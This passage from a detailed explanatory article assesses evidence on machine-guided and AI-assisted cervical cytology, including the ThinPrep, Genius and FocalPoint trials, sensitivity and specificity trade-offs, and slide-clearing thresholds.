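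These three slides lowered the estimated sensitivity for ASC-US or worse from about 83% to 75.6% by hand and from about 90% to 82.0% with the machine. The gap between the methods hardly changed. The adjustment is imprecise, because one more ASC-US slide among the 428 checked would have added another 20 to the estimated misses. The check found no high-grade slides, so it did not affect the HSIL figures.

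### The Genius trial

To test Genius, Hologic used a smaller set of slides with many more abnormal ones. Four laboratories read 1,994 slides that Hologic had selected by diagnosis and made from leftover specimens. Each laboratory had three teams of one cytotechnologist and one pathologist, and all three teams read every slide at their site. They read the slides by hand first, then with the ThinPrep imager, then with Genius. The rounds were at least 14 days apart, and the slides were in a new random order each time.

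A separate panel of three teams read all 1,994 slides, including those that every reader had called normal. If at least two teams agreed on a diagnosis, it became the reference. Otherwise, the panel's pathologists decided together at a shared microscope. They judged 34 slides unsatisfactory. The remaining 1,960 gave 5,880 readings for each method, and FDA's summary reports these results.

| Threshold | By hand: sensitivity / specificity | ThinPrep imager: sensitivity / specificity | Genius: sensitivity / specificity |
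|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US or worse | 90.1% / 92.2% | 91.6% / 92.6% | 91.7% / 91.0% |
| LSIL or worse | 84.7% / 94.1% | 87.7% / 93.3% | 89.1% / 91.7% |
| ASC-H or worse | 79.6% / 97.0% | 84.3% / 96.4% | 87.8% / 94.2% |
| HSIL or worse | 74.0% / 97.2% | 77.9% / 96.6% | 81.5% / 94.8% |

For HSIL or worse, Genius raised sensitivity by 7.5 percentage points compared with reading by hand (95% interval 4.0 to 11.4) and lowered specificity by 2.4 points. At the American rates given earlier, 10,000 slides from ordinary screening would include about 50 precancerous and 9,570 normal ones. If the trial's results held, readers using Genius would correctly label about four more of the 50 as high grade. They would also give a high-grade report to about 51 more women with normal slides, because in the trial they called 0.85% of normal slides HSIL or cancer, compared with 0.32% by hand. The figure of 51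 is probably too high, since readers may well raise fewer false alarms in routine work than they did in the trial.

#### Where the 28.8% reduction comes from

FDA's summary reports that Genius reduced false negatives for HSIL or worse by 28.8%. Readers placed 26% of high-grade and cancer slides below HSIL when they reviewed by hand and 18.5% when they used Genius. The 28.8% is that 7.5-point difference divided by 26%.

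In most of these false negatives, the reader reported an abnormality but graded it too low. In manual review, readers placed 223 of 858 readings too low, but called only 24 of them normal. With Genius, the total fell to 159, of which 27 were called normal. The whole improvement came from readers choosing a more serious abnormal category, not from calling fewer high-grade slides normal. That still has value, since a woman whose high-grade slide gets a milder label may wait longer for a colposcopy.

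| Reference diagnosis | Called normal by hand | Called normal with Genius |
|---|---|---|
| ASC-US | 118 of 459 (25.7%) | 113 (24.6%) |
| Atypical gland cells | 7 of 21 (33.3%) | 7 (33.3%) |
| LSIL | 31 of 579 (5.4%) | 11 (1.9%) |
| ASC-H | 30 of 210 (14.3%) | 19 (9.0%) |
| HSIL | 23 of 762 (3.0%) | 23 (3.0%) |
| Cancer | 1 of 96 (1.0%) | 4 (4.2%) |
| All abnormal | 210 of 2,127 (9.9%) | 177 (8.3%) |

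With Genius, readers reported fewer LSIL and ASC-H slides as normal. The ASC-H result matters because some of those women have high-grade disease. There was no change for HSIL. Readers reported more cancer slides as normal with Genius, but that result comes from only 32 slides, each read by three teams, so it is weak evidence about whether Genius makes readers miss cancers.

#### Large differences between laboratories

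The average also hides very different results at the four sites.

| Site | Sensitivity for HSIL or worse, by hand | With Genius | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% | +4.9 (−2.4 to 12.3) |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% | −10.0 (−17.0 to −4.1) |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% | +29.4 (22.4 to 37.5) |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% | +8.3 (0.0 to 15.7) |

Site 3 accounts for 60 of the 64 additional readings that Genius users correctly placed at HSIL or worse. Without that site, sensitivity would have been 80.1% by hand and 80.7% with Genius. Leaving out site 2 instead would raise the gain from Genius to about 14 percentage points. An average that depends so heavily on which laboratories took part is a poor predictor of results at any other laboratory.

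Sensitivity varied more across the four sites when they read by hand (54.4% to 87.4%) than when they used Genius (77.5% to 86.7%). Genius may therefore help weak readers and hold back strong ones. This is only a guess from four sites, but a laboratory could test it by measuring its own manual sensitivity before buying.

### How much the trial designs can bear

#### Extra abnormal slides

In the Genius trial, the panel judged 36% of the satisfactory slides abnormal, many times the share in ordinary screening. This kept the trial to a practical size. It included 286 slides with HSIL or cancer. If half a percent of slides showed HSIL or cancer, Hologic would have needed about 57,000 consecutive slides to get that many, and each slide needed nine readings. The ThinPrep trial, with 9,550 mostly routine slides, had only 139 high-grade or cancer slides. Only one of these was a cancer, so Cytyc had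 to test cancers separately on 33 specially prepared slides.

Adding abnormal slides does not by itself distort sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from abnormal slides and specificity only from normal ones. But the added slides may be easier or harder to read than usual, and readers may behave differently. The ThinPrep imager is useful for testing these effects because Hologic used it as the comparison in two later trials with many added abnormal slides: the Genius trial and a trial of the Integrated Imager, which combines the ThinPrep system's scanner and microscope in one unit.

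| Trial in which people used the ThinPrep imager | Sensitivity, HSIL or worse | Specificity, ASC-US or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, mostly routine slides | 79.9% | 97.8% |
| Integrated Imager trial, abnormal slides added | 59.6% | 89.8% |
| Genius trial, abnormal slides added | 77.9% | 92.6% |

The sensitivity of the same type of machine ranged from 60% to 80% across trials, so comparing two products using figures from separate trials is unreliable. Readers also called many more normal slides abnormal in the later trials. They may have come to expect disease, or the normal slides may have been harder to judge. Hologic planned to include about 1,060 normal slides in the Genius trial, but the panel judged 1,251 normal, so some had probably entered with an abnormal diagnosis. Comparisons within each trial are more trustworthy because both methods were tested on the same slides.

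#### A panel instead of tissue

A panel can only judge what is on the slide. If a woman has CIN3 but none of the abnormal cells reached the glass, the panel calls her slide normal, and a reader who does the same is counted as correct. Experts may also see HSIL when a biopsy would show nothing. Sensitivity in these trials therefore means agreement with experts about cells, which may differ from sensitivity for CIN2+.

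It is reasonable to accept this because a slide-reading machine can't find cells that aren't on the slide, and counting sampling failures against it would make the comparison less clear. Biopsies also miss lesions, and performing them on thousands of women with normal slides would be hard to justify.

The larger worry is how much the reference depends on the experts. Of the 994 slides in the ThinPrep trial that at least one reading had found abnormal, the panel called 361 normal. Hologic aimed to include about 225 ASC-H slides in the Genius trial, but the panel placed only 70 in that category. Making new slides from leftover fluid may explain some of the drop, but its size suggests that experts also disagree about where ASC-H begins. The panel may also have missed a few abnormal cells that the network found, in which case a correct reading by Genius would have counted as a false alarm. A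 sensible compromise would be to use a panel for all slides and add biopsy results for women who had already had a biopsy.

#### Reading the same slides again

Readers worked by hand first in both the ThinPrep trial and the Genius trial. They might have remembered difficult slides, or become better or more suspicious with practice, and any resulting gain would have looked like an effect of the machine. In the Genius trial, sensitivity for HSIL or worse rose from 74.0% in the first round to 77.9% in the second and 81.5% in the third, while specificity fell each time. Better tools could produce this pattern, but so could readers gradually realising that the set contained many abnormal slides.

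Hologic has a reasonable defence for putting Genius last. Few people would remember one slide among about 500 after two weeks and a reshuffle. At site 2, sensitivity was lower with Genius than by hand, even though Genius came last. In the Integrated Imager trial, readers used the new machine first and the older one two weeks later, yet sensitivity for HSIL or worse was higher with the new one (67.5% compared with 59.6%). Order therefore can't fully explain the gains in these trials. But half the teams could easily have started with Genius, and then nobody would need to guess how much of the 7.5-point difference came from the order.

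#### Companies testing their own products

The manufacturers organised the evidence for all three approvals, as FDA's process expects. Some of the researchers also had continuing ties to the work. *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials* (Patten, Lee and colleagues, 1997) lists NeoPath as the first author's employer. Two of its co-authors, Wilbur and Colgan, also co-wrote the 1998 paper on clearing slides. Pawlick, another author of the 1998 paper, later called clearing "a godsend".

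Requiring companies to pay for the trials spares the public the cost. FDA tried to limit the companies' influence by asking for the full protocol in advance, outside sites, and readers who did not know earlier results. Publication also helps, because FDA's Genius summary includes the unfavourable cancer figures and the results for every site, so anyone can check the 28.8% claim. Companies still choose the comparison and the slides, and those choices can matter more than any error in the analysis.

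A study of PAPNET, the early second-check machine, shows why laboratories also need evidence from people who don't sell the machine. Researchers at the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology used it to recheck 5,478 slides that people had called normal. They found unusual cells on six, but an expert panel found no precancer on any of those, according to an Associated Press story reprinted in The Dark Report. A PAPNET check cost $9.38 per slide, while a technician's reading cost about $3. The researchers thought the machine might be worth its cost in laboratories with more abnormal slides or less accurate technicians. Approval had shown that PAPNET could find missed abnormalities, but not that a particular laboratory missed enough of them to justify the cost.

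### From class III to class II

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. For most class III devices, the highest-risk group, a company needs premarket approval and must show with its own evidence that the product is safe and effective. AutoPap and the ThinPrep imager both went through premarket approval. A new type of device with no close equivalent on the market automatically starts in class III, but the company can file a De Novo request asking FDA to place it in class II.

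Hologic made this request for Genius. FDA granted it and created a class II category for digital imaging systems that use AI to help people read Pap slides. Devices in the category must meet special controls, requirements written for that type of product. To address the risk that the gallery omits abnormal cells, FDA relies on studies of the device and on labelling that explains its methods, performance and limitations. To address the risk that people misread the images, it also relies on user training.

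A device's FDA class is a poor guide to how much the device decides. The ThinPrep imager is in class III and Genius is in class II, although a person reads selected images from every slide with both. The route to market changed, and FDA came to believe that it could manage the known risks with standard requirements. This reasoning would not easily apply to a machine that clears slides without human review, because FDA's case for Genius depends on trained people interpreting the images.

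Class II also helps competitors, because a later product of the same type can usually enter the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to Genius, without full premarket approval. This should bring more choice and lower costs, but small losses in sensitivity could add up from one product to the next. If three successive products were each 2 points less sensitive than the one before, the third would be 6 points less sensitive than Genius, even though every comparison looked acceptable. Including manual reading in each trial would reveal the decline. Hologic's Genius trial included it, but its Integrated Imager trial compared the new machine only with the old one. Techcyte's SureView, still limited to research in the United States in 2026, could be a candidate for the class II route.

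## Measuring misses when people read only what the machine selects

Manufacturers ran the approval trials of guided reading and judged the results against panels of experts. *MAVARIC* (Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology), a larger, publicly funded British trial, judged its results against tissue. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) reported that people guided by a machine found 8% less CIN2+ than people who searched the same slides by hand, and they saw no justification for bringing the machines into the national screening programme.

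### How the British trial worked

Between March 2006 and February 2009, the researchers collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester and included 72,837 of them in the study. Nearly all the women were aged 25 to 64 and had come for routine screening. Colposcopy clinics supplied a small number of extra samples to raise the share of abnormal slides. The researchers randomly assigned general practices to ThinPrep or SurePath vials, which let them test both the ThinPrep Imaging System and the FocalPoint Guided Screener. One large laboratory read all the slides.

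The researchers also randomly assigned the samples to two arms. In the manual arm, staff read 24,566 slides by hand only. In the paired arm, they read 48,271 slides both by hand and with a machine, and each reading followed the laboratory's normal procedure through to a final result. Staff reading by hand did not know which slides would also get a machine-guided reading, so they had no reason to take less care with those slides.

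When the two results differed, the worse one decided the woman's care. A high-grade result led to colposcopy. After a low-grade result, the laboratory tested the leftover fluid for HPV and referred only the women who tested positive. Women with two normal results returned to routine screening. The pathologists who examined the tissue did not know how anyone had read the slide.

Acting on the worse result meant that no woman lost a diagnosis because a machine had taken part. It also made the comparison fair. If only the manual result had counted, women whose disease showed up only in the guided reading would never have had a biopsy, and guided reading would have looked worse than it was.

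### What a paired comparison can measure

The researchers found 707 women with CIN2+ in the paired arm. The table below uses invented counts of about that size to show how the researchers could calculate a ratio.

| Women with CIN2+ | Guided reading abnormal | Guided reading normal |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading abnormal | 610 | 75 |
| Manual reading normal | 20 | Unknown |

Manual reading finds 610 + 75 = 685 women, and guided reading finds 610 + 20 = 630. The relative sensitivity is 630/685, or 0.92, matching the trial's result. The calculation leaves out the last cell, which is unknown because women with two normal results had no biopsy. The sensitivities themselves could be very different for the same ratio, depending on how many of those women had CIN2+.

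| CIN2+ missed by both methods | Manual sensitivity | Guided sensitivity | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 89.4% | 7.8 |
| 162 | 79.0% | 72.7% | 6.3 |
| 695 | 48.9% | 45.0% | 3.9 |

Kitchener and colleagues put the absolute loss at 6.3 percentage points. This estimate depends on both the measured 8% relative loss and an assumption that manual reading finds 79% of disease. The assumption would be hard to check because, if the middle row were right, doctors who performed colposcopy on 1,000 women with two normal results would find only three or four cases.

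The 95% interval for the relative sensitivity is 0.89 to 0.95. The trial's executive summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, apparently a misprint. The interval is narrow because the trial used both methods on the same slides, so only the disagreements add uncertainty. The invented counts, with 95 disagreements, give the same interval. If the 685 and 630 cases had come from two separate groups of women, the interval would be about 0.83 to 1.02, and nobody could rule out that the methods were equally good.

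Comparing the trial's two arms shows the same problem with real numbers. The manual arm found CIN2+ in 1.6% of women and the paired arm in 1.5% (p = 0.10). The paired arm should have found slightly more, because each slide had two chances to come out abnormal. The difference is most likely due to random variation, which could still hide an 8% loss even with tens of thousands of women in each arm.

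Guided reading produced fewer false alarms, with a relative specificity of 1.006 (95% interval 1.005 to 1.007). If manual specificity is about 95%, guided reading of 10,000 women like those in the trial would find roughly 11 fewer women with CIN2+ and give roughly 55 fewer women a false alarm. Kitchener and colleagues considered the gain in specificity too small to matter clinically. That seems right for Britain, where the HPV test would have spared some of the 55 a colposcopy anyway. For the more serious disease, CIN3 or worse, guided reading was 5% less sensitive, a smaller loss than for CIN2+.

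### Most misses were in plain view

The final results disagreed on 1,850 of the 48,271 paired slides (3.8%). On 625 of these, one result was normal and the other was inadequate, which gives little evidence about missed disease. The rest included disagreements in both directions, but manual reading detected more abnormalities overall. Kitchener and colleagues counted 47 high-grade abnormalities that only manual reading detected, along with 192 low-grade ones in women who tested positive for HPV.

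The low-grade slides accounted for much of the lost CIN2+. According to Kitchener and colleagues, the women whom only manual reading would have referred were about as likely to have CIN2+ as women with mild changes and a positive HPV test, whom the programme already sent for colposcopy. This suggests that the low-grade readings were not merely overcautious.

In most of the cases that guided reading missed in the study, the machine had shown the reader the abnormal cells, so these were interpretation errors rather than selection errors.

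This finding affects what a laboratory should try to fix. The sensitivity of guided reading is roughly the product of two shares:

sensitivity = share of cases in which the machine shows abnormal cells × share of those in which the reader recognises them

Suppose the machine shows readers abnormal cells in 97% of cases, and they recognise the abnormality in 75% of those. Sensitivity is 0.97 × 0.75, or about 73%. A perfect selection algorithm would raise it only to 75%, still below the 79% assumed for manual reading. If readers instead recognised 85%, sensitivity would be 82% with no change to the machine. Training, slower reading or a lower threshold for searching the whole slide might therefore achieve more than better software. But these shares are invented, and "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, so a laboratory should count its own errors of each kind before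 paying for either remedy.

The two kinds of error are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. Someone who searches a whole slide may come across 10 abnormal cells, while the selected fields may contain only three. If a reader has a 30% chance of recognising each cell, independently of the others, the reader catches the case 97% of the time with 10 cells and 66% of the time with three. An auditor would find abnormal cells in the fields and blame the reader, even though the machine's selection made the case harder. This could explain why low-grade slides caused so much trouble, since each abnormal cell on them looks nearly normal.

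Hindsight may push the count in the same direction. Experts who know they are looking for missed disease may see abnormalities too readily, as in the Polish audit of normal slides described earlier. Mixing the missed cases with fields from healthy women and hiding which is which would show how often this happens.

### How well the selection itself performs

The FDA's summary of the Genius system describes a study of selection errors. Cytotechnologists examined the galleries from 30 abnormal slides and found at least one abnormal image in every reading. This fits the British finding that selection errors were the smaller problem.

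Thirty abnormal slides are too few to show how often the machine leaves out every abnormal cell on a slide. A machine that did so on one abnormal slide in 20 would still have about a 21% chance of getting through 30 without a failure. With no failures in 30, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is larger than the whole loss in the British trial. To show that the rate is below 1%, Hologic would need about 300 abnormal slides without a failure. Having more people read the same 30 slides doesn't help much, because the machine shows every reader the same cells.

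A gallery is most likely to omit disease when the slide has only a few dozen abnormal cells, and a small set of slides picked to represent each diagnosis may include hardly any such slides. The standard for success was also lenient, because readers sometimes marked images from normal slides as abnormal. Finding an "abnormal" image therefore doesn't prove that the gallery contained a truly abnormal cell. A better test would take consecutive women with CIN2+ on biopsy, have experts locate the abnormal cells on each full slide, and check whether those cells appear in the gallery.

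### Studies in which the machine helped

Davey and colleagues reported the opposite result from a Sydney study in the *BMJ* in 2007. Clinicians took one sample from each of 55,164 women, made a conventional smear and put what remained on the brush into a ThinPrep vial. Staff read the smear by hand and the ThinPrep slide with the imager. They classified 7.4% of the ThinPrep slides as abnormal, compared with 6.0% of the smears. They classified 1.8% of the ThinPrep slides as unsatisfactory, compared with 3.1% of the smears.

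Davey and colleagues then looked at biopsies from women for whom only one method gave a result of CIN1 or worse, on a tissue grading scale that Australian laboratories also used for slides. Of the 550 women flagged only by the imager reading, 380 had a biopsy, and 133 of those biopsies showed high-grade disease. Of the 294 flagged only by the smear, 210 had a biopsy, and 62 showed high-grade disease. The imager readings found 71 more cases, or 1.29 per 1,000 women, with 170 more biopsies.

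Staff made the smear first and the imager's slide from what was left of the sample, which should if anything have put the imager at a disadvantage. But the study changed both how staff prepared the slide and how they read it. If liquid-based slides allowed readers to find 15% more disease and guided reading then lost 8%, the combination would still find about 6% more (1.15 × 0.92 = 1.06). The Australian result for the combination could therefore be consistent with the British result for the machine. The 15% is only an illustration, because the evidence on liquid-based slides conflicts.

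In a more recent randomised crossover trial in China, Xue and colleagues tested a deep-learning system, a neural network with many layers, on slides from 1,920 women. Four cytopathologists with one to three years of experience read each slide once with the system and once by ordinary microscopy, at least four weeks apart. The researchers randomly chose half of the slides to be read with the system first. This avoids a weakness of the ThinPrep and Genius approval trials, in which the manual reading always came first.

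| | By microscope | With the system | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.3% | 85.7% | +14.3 (7.6 to 21.1) |
| Specificity | 85.1% | 86.5% | +1.4 (−1.0 to 3.8) |

Xue and colleagues had set two criteria for success beforehand. Sensitivity had to rise by more than 5 points, and specificity could not fall by 5 points or more. The results met both criteria. The typical reading time fell from 175 seconds to about 30.

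According to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), two senior cytopathologists set the reference diagnosis, a third settled disagreements, and biopsy confirmation was not required. The readers also knew when they had the system's help and that they were being studied. Knowing this can change how hard people concentrate, though it is difficult to see how that alone could produce a 14-point difference.

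### Why the results differ

Readers' skill seems the best single explanation. The Chinese readers were beginners, and at the microscope they missed more than a quarter of the abnormal slides. The Genius results also fit, since the laboratory that did worst by hand gained most from the system and the one that did best by hand did worse with it. Part of that pattern may be luck, because a laboratory that happens to do badly in one round will probably do better in the next. But *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) gives similar evidence from community screening, comparing a model with senior cytopathologists. The model found 87.8% of disease and the cytopathologists 85.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The model's specificity was 83.1%, compared with 90.1% for the cytopathologists, which would mean 700 more false alarms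 among 10,000 healthy women.

The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. The Chinese crossover trial measured agreement with experts about cells, and ReachMD lists the detection of ASC-US among the areas of improvement. A reader can agree with experts much more often without finding much more precancer. The ThinPrep approval trial also showed its clearest gain on ASC-US slides. In Manchester, though, it was on low-grade slides that guided reading did worse, so the choice of outcome can't fully explain the differences between studies. Studies with a tissue outcome don't all favour manual reading, either. In a large Chinese screening population, AI-assisted reading was 5.8% more sensitive for CIN2+ than manual reading (95% interval 3.0% to 8.6%), with slightly lower specificity.

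Speed may explain the misses, because the British readers read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machines. Yet the Chinese beginners read almost six times as fast with help and found more. Speed may still harm the work of readers who are already good, since they have more accuracy to lose by hurrying. Separating the effect of speed from that of the machine's help would require a trial that holds reading time constant.

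The devices were also a generation apart. A modern network may well select better cells than the older machines in the British trial. But most of the British misses happened after the machine had selected abnormal cells, so better selection alone would probably not have closed the gap. A sorted gallery might also help with interpretation by showing the reader the most suspicious cells side by side. For a laboratory with experienced staff, the British trial remains the strongest reason for caution, but the newer results justify testing a modern system on the laboratory's own slides rather than assuming the British result still applies.

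### Do readers trust the machine too much?

People who work with automated advice sometimes stop checking it. In guided reading, they might assume that anything the machine did not select is normal, or they might accept the machine's assessment of the cells it did select.

Readers who stop after 22 normal fields are following instructions, so the procedure itself requires them to trust the machine's selection. That probably explains why readers in the ThinPrep trial recorded fewer infections and recognised fewer unsatisfactory slides when they used the machine. A reader with a gallery and a full scan on the same screen could look further, but 30 seconds a slide leaves almost no time to do so.

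The Chinese crossover trial offers some direct evidence on the second kind. Working without a reader, the system had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 84.0%, according to ReachMD. The assisted readers reached 85.7% and 86.5%. Out of every 100 abnormal slides, the system flagged about 92 and the readers reported about 86. The readers must therefore have rejected at least six correct warnings, and more if they found any of the eight slides the system missed. Out of every 100 normal slides, the system flagged 16, and the readers rejected at least two or three of these false warnings. The readers were beginners, who might be expected to defer most, but they still overruled the system on both abnormal and normal slides. They would have caught more abnormal slides by trusting it more, though with more false alarms.

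The British misses don't look like simple deference either, and habit may explain them better. The ThinPrep imager doesn't classify any of its 22 fields as normal or abnormal, so a reader who calls abnormal cells normal is not repeating the machine's mistake. Someone who reads 100 slides a day with this machine sees 2,200 selected fields. If five of the slides are abnormal, at most 110 of those fields can contain abnormal cells, and the other 2,090 show the most suspicious-looking parts of normal slides. After months of this, a reader could easily learn to discount cells that look slightly wrong, which would mean trusting the machine's selection too little.

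Measuring over-reliance properly requires slides on which the machine is wrong. Researchers could collect abnormal slides whose galleries contain no abnormal cells and have people read them both with and without the machine. If readers found 70 of 100 by hand and 10 with the gallery, relying on the selection would account for the 60 additional misses. Cytology seems to lack such a study. *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) has the nearest design. It compared how 108 cytopathologists read 1,620 slides without help and in three assisted modes, called concurrent, second and triage.

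Concurrent reading generally means that people see the machine's output from the start. In second reading, they form their own opinion before seeing the output, so researchers can count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. Overall accuracy would not reveal these changes. If a machine corrects 20 errors and causes five, accuracy improves, but a laboratory would still want to know about the five, particularly if they were high-grade slides. Second reading takes longer, however, because the person has to search the slide before getting any help.

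### The cost of each case found

The machine in the British trial did not save enough money to screen more women or test them more often. Such savings might have justified using it even though it missed some disease. Kitchener and colleagues estimated the overall cost of each case detected.

| Disease found | Guided reading (95% interval) | Manual reading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CIN2 or worse | £2,892 (£2,720 to £3,098) | £2,838 (£2,676 to £3,030) |
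| CIN3 or worse | £4,762 (£4,378 to £5,245) | £4,775 (£4,400 to £5,244) |

The costs per case are practically the same, even though reading is much faster. Equipment charges evidently offset much of the saving in staff time, and the costs of guided reading were spread over fewer cases. The prices came from the manufacturers, so a large discount could change the result.

Manual reading cost slightly more in total but also found more disease, a trade-off that averages hide. Kitchener and colleagues calculated that manual reading would be more cost-effective for a health service willing to pay at least £5,000 for each additional case of CIN2+ found. Using a model of costs and benefits over women's lifetimes, they estimated that manual reading would cost £20,000 to £30,000 per year of life saved. In that range NICE, Britain's health technology assessor, would neither accept nor reject it on cost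 grounds alone, so the economic case against the machines was weak.

Kitchener and colleagues recommended against guided reading mainly because it lost sensitivity, but also because the savings were doubtful and the readers preferred manual work. They said they would reconsider if conclusive evidence resolved the concerns about sensitivity and the costs improved significantly. Their advice suited a service with enough trained people to read every slide by hand. Where a shortage of readers means that slides wait for months or women go unscreened, an 8% loss of sensitivity could be the smaller harm. The researchers were more favourable to FocalPoint's other function, picking out slides that no one needs to read.

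## Measuring misses among slides nobody reads

When a machine clears a slide, there is no human reading to compare with its result. A miss is discovered only if someone reads cleared slides for a study or if the woman is later found to have disease. Researchers have tested FocalPoint both ways, and the results seem to conflict on whether the machine or a person misses more.

### Reading the cleared slides anyway

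MAVARIC, the British trial of guided reading, also tested FocalPoint's "no further review" label. Staff read the slides in the paired arm by hand, including those that FocalPoint would have cleared, so the researchers could count how many of the cleared slides came from women with CIN2+. Kitchener and colleagues report that FocalPoint cleared 22% of slides, which accounted for 3.1% of the detected CIN2+. Most of those cases came from outside routine screening. If the laboratory had used the label only for routine samples, it would have missed less than 1% of detected CIN2+.

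The table applies these figures to 100,000 women, 1.5% of whom have CIN2+ that a person reading the slides by hand would detect.

| | All samples | Routine samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Slides cleared | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Detectable CIN2+ in all 100,000 women | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| CIN2+ among cleared slides | About 46 | Under 15 |
| Share of cleared slides with CIN2+ | 0.21% | Under 0.07% |

If the laboratory had picked 22,000 slides at random, about 330 would have come from women with detectable CIN2+. FocalPoint's scoring therefore keeps most, but not all, slides from such women out of the archive.

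The percentages are based on very few women. Nuttall (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Quality Improvement Potential of Computer Assisted Screening Technology*, notes that a Welsh study of 45,317 slides was more than twice the size of the FocalPoint part of MAVARIC, so that part must have had fewer than 22,700 slides. With CIN2+ in 1.5% of them, 3.1% of the cases would be about 10 women. The true share could easily be anywhere from 1.5% to 5.5%. The figure for routine samples probably depends on three cases or fewer.

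A human reader can't come out worse than the machine in this comparison, because MAVARIC counted a case among the cleared slides only if manual reading led to its discovery. The 46 are therefore cases that a reader finds and the machine does not, and cases that both miss are left out. If readers find 79% of the disease on these slides, as Kitchener and colleagues assumed for slides in general, the cleared slides contain about 58 cases and a reader would miss 12 of them. Readers may well do worse here, since a low-scoring slide probably has few abnormal cells or inconspicuous ones. If they find only half, the slides contain 92 cases and readers miss 46.

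### Waiting for disease to appear

In the Welsh study, four laboratories ran SurePath slides through FocalPoint between 2006 and 2011. *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019) compares later disease in women whose slides the machine cleared with that in women whose slides people had read in full and called negative. Nuttall gives the counts.

| | Cleared by FocalPoint (8,130 slides) | Called negative by people (93,473 slides) |
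|---|---|---|
| CIN2+ within two years | 9 (0.11%) | 208 (0.22%) |
| CIN2+ within three years | 19 (0.23%) | 366 (0.39%) |
| Cancer within three years | 2 (0.025%) | 21 (0.022%) |

The difference in CIN2+ is probably not due to chance (p = 0.027 at three years). In his thesis, Nuttall concluded that clearing was "demonstrably superior to manual primary screening" because it produced fewer false negatives.

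That conclusion goes too far, because the two groups contain different kinds of slides. FocalPoint clears only the slides it scores as most normal, about a fifth of the total, while the human group includes every slide that people called negative, however difficult. If people read all the slides and the machine then ranked the ones they called negative, the fifth ranked most normal would probably have less later disease than the rest, even though the same people had read them all. Researchers have to compare the machine and human readers on the same slides, as MAVARIC did, to find out whether the machine performs better.

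The Welsh slides in both groups also got a rapid human check for obvious abnormalities. In the first phase, FocalPoint cleared 2,842 slides, and the laboratories' final reports classified 78 as abnormal, all but one of them borderline or mild. In the second phase, people found high-grade changes on 11 cleared slides, and biopsies confirmed CIN2+ in nine of the women. The follow-up group presumably excludes these women, since the laboratories had already caught their disease. If nobody had checked the slides and all nine cases had been diagnosed within three years, the total would have been 28 rather than 19, or 0.34%, close to the human figure of 0.39%. Even this may understate the machine's misses, because it leaves out any CIN2+ in women with borderline or mild results.

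The cancers matter most, but there are too few to support a firm conclusion. Two in 8,130 is 2.5 per 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 9. The human rate was 2.2 per 10,000. In a Polish programme where people read the slides, Macios and colleagues found 613 cancers after normal reports, or 2.1 per 10,000 normal slides. FocalPoint's result is compatible with these rates, but also with a rate four times as high.

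Later disease is an imperfect measure of missed lesions. Wales invited women every three years, so some missed lesions would have come to light only at the next test, just after the study stopped counting. Some of the lesions it did count were new. A low score is based on the cells on the slide and may be a poor guide to whether a woman has HPV. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors by the combined use of liquid-based cytology, computer-assisted cytology and HPV DNA testing* found high-risk HPV about as often in women whose slides AutoPap scored low (43 of 462) as in those whose slides it scored high (44 of 447). Some women whose slides were correctly cleared will therefore develop precancer before their next test.

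### When high-grade slides fell below the threshold

The 11 high-grade slides found among those FocalPoint had cleared in the second Welsh phase came as a shock. The first phase had only one among 2,842 cleared slides. By the time of the investigation, the laboratories had scanned 16,932 slides in the second phase. If FocalPoint had cleared about a fifth of them, the rate of high-grade slides among those cleared was roughly nine times the first-phase rate. Three of the 11 came from a single run of the machine.

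The supplier and manufacturer found that the instrument was working to specification. When staff set the clearing threshold to zero and rescanned the affected batches, the machine showed the abnormal cells. It had already been able to locate them, but had scored the slides too low to be sent to a reader.

Nuttall's explanation is that the laboratories calibrated the system once, on 250 slides, for all four sites. Two of the sites then received an unusually large number of high-grade slides. There were more abnormal slides than the calibration allowed for, so some fell in the ranking and ended up in the cleared group. This is still a hypothesis, but it resembles FDA's reported concern about high-risk slides. The Welsh experience also weakens the American users' reply to FDA, because a fixed threshold protects women only if the scores don't shift. The manufacturer increased the calibration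 set to 1,000 slides and added continuous checks.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold clears more slides and lets more disease through. *Robust whole slide image analysis for cervical cancer screening using deep learning* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports results at two thresholds for the same 1,170 test slides, 447 of which experts had judged abnormal. At the lower threshold, the network would exclude 49.3% of the normal slides without missing any abnormal ones. At the higher threshold, it had a specificity of 93.5% and a sensitivity of 95.1%.

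The table shows what those rates would mean for 10,000 slides from ordinary screening, 500 of them abnormal, if the laboratory archived every slide the network called normal.

| Setting | Normal slides cleared | Abnormal slides cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,684 | 0 |
| Looser | 8,883 | About 25 |

At the looser setting, about one cleared slide in 360 is abnormal. Loosening the threshold clears about 4,200 more slides, and all 25 abnormal slides are among them, a rate of one in 170. Someone choosing a threshold should look at the rate of disease in the next group of slides it would clear, because the easy slides already cleared lower the overall rate.

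Kitchener and colleagues considered a similar step for FocalPoint, leaving the next-lowest fifths of the ranking unread as well. This saved money, but they thought it unlikely to be worthwhile for a health service willing to pay more than £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ detected.

#### A threshold taken from the test slides

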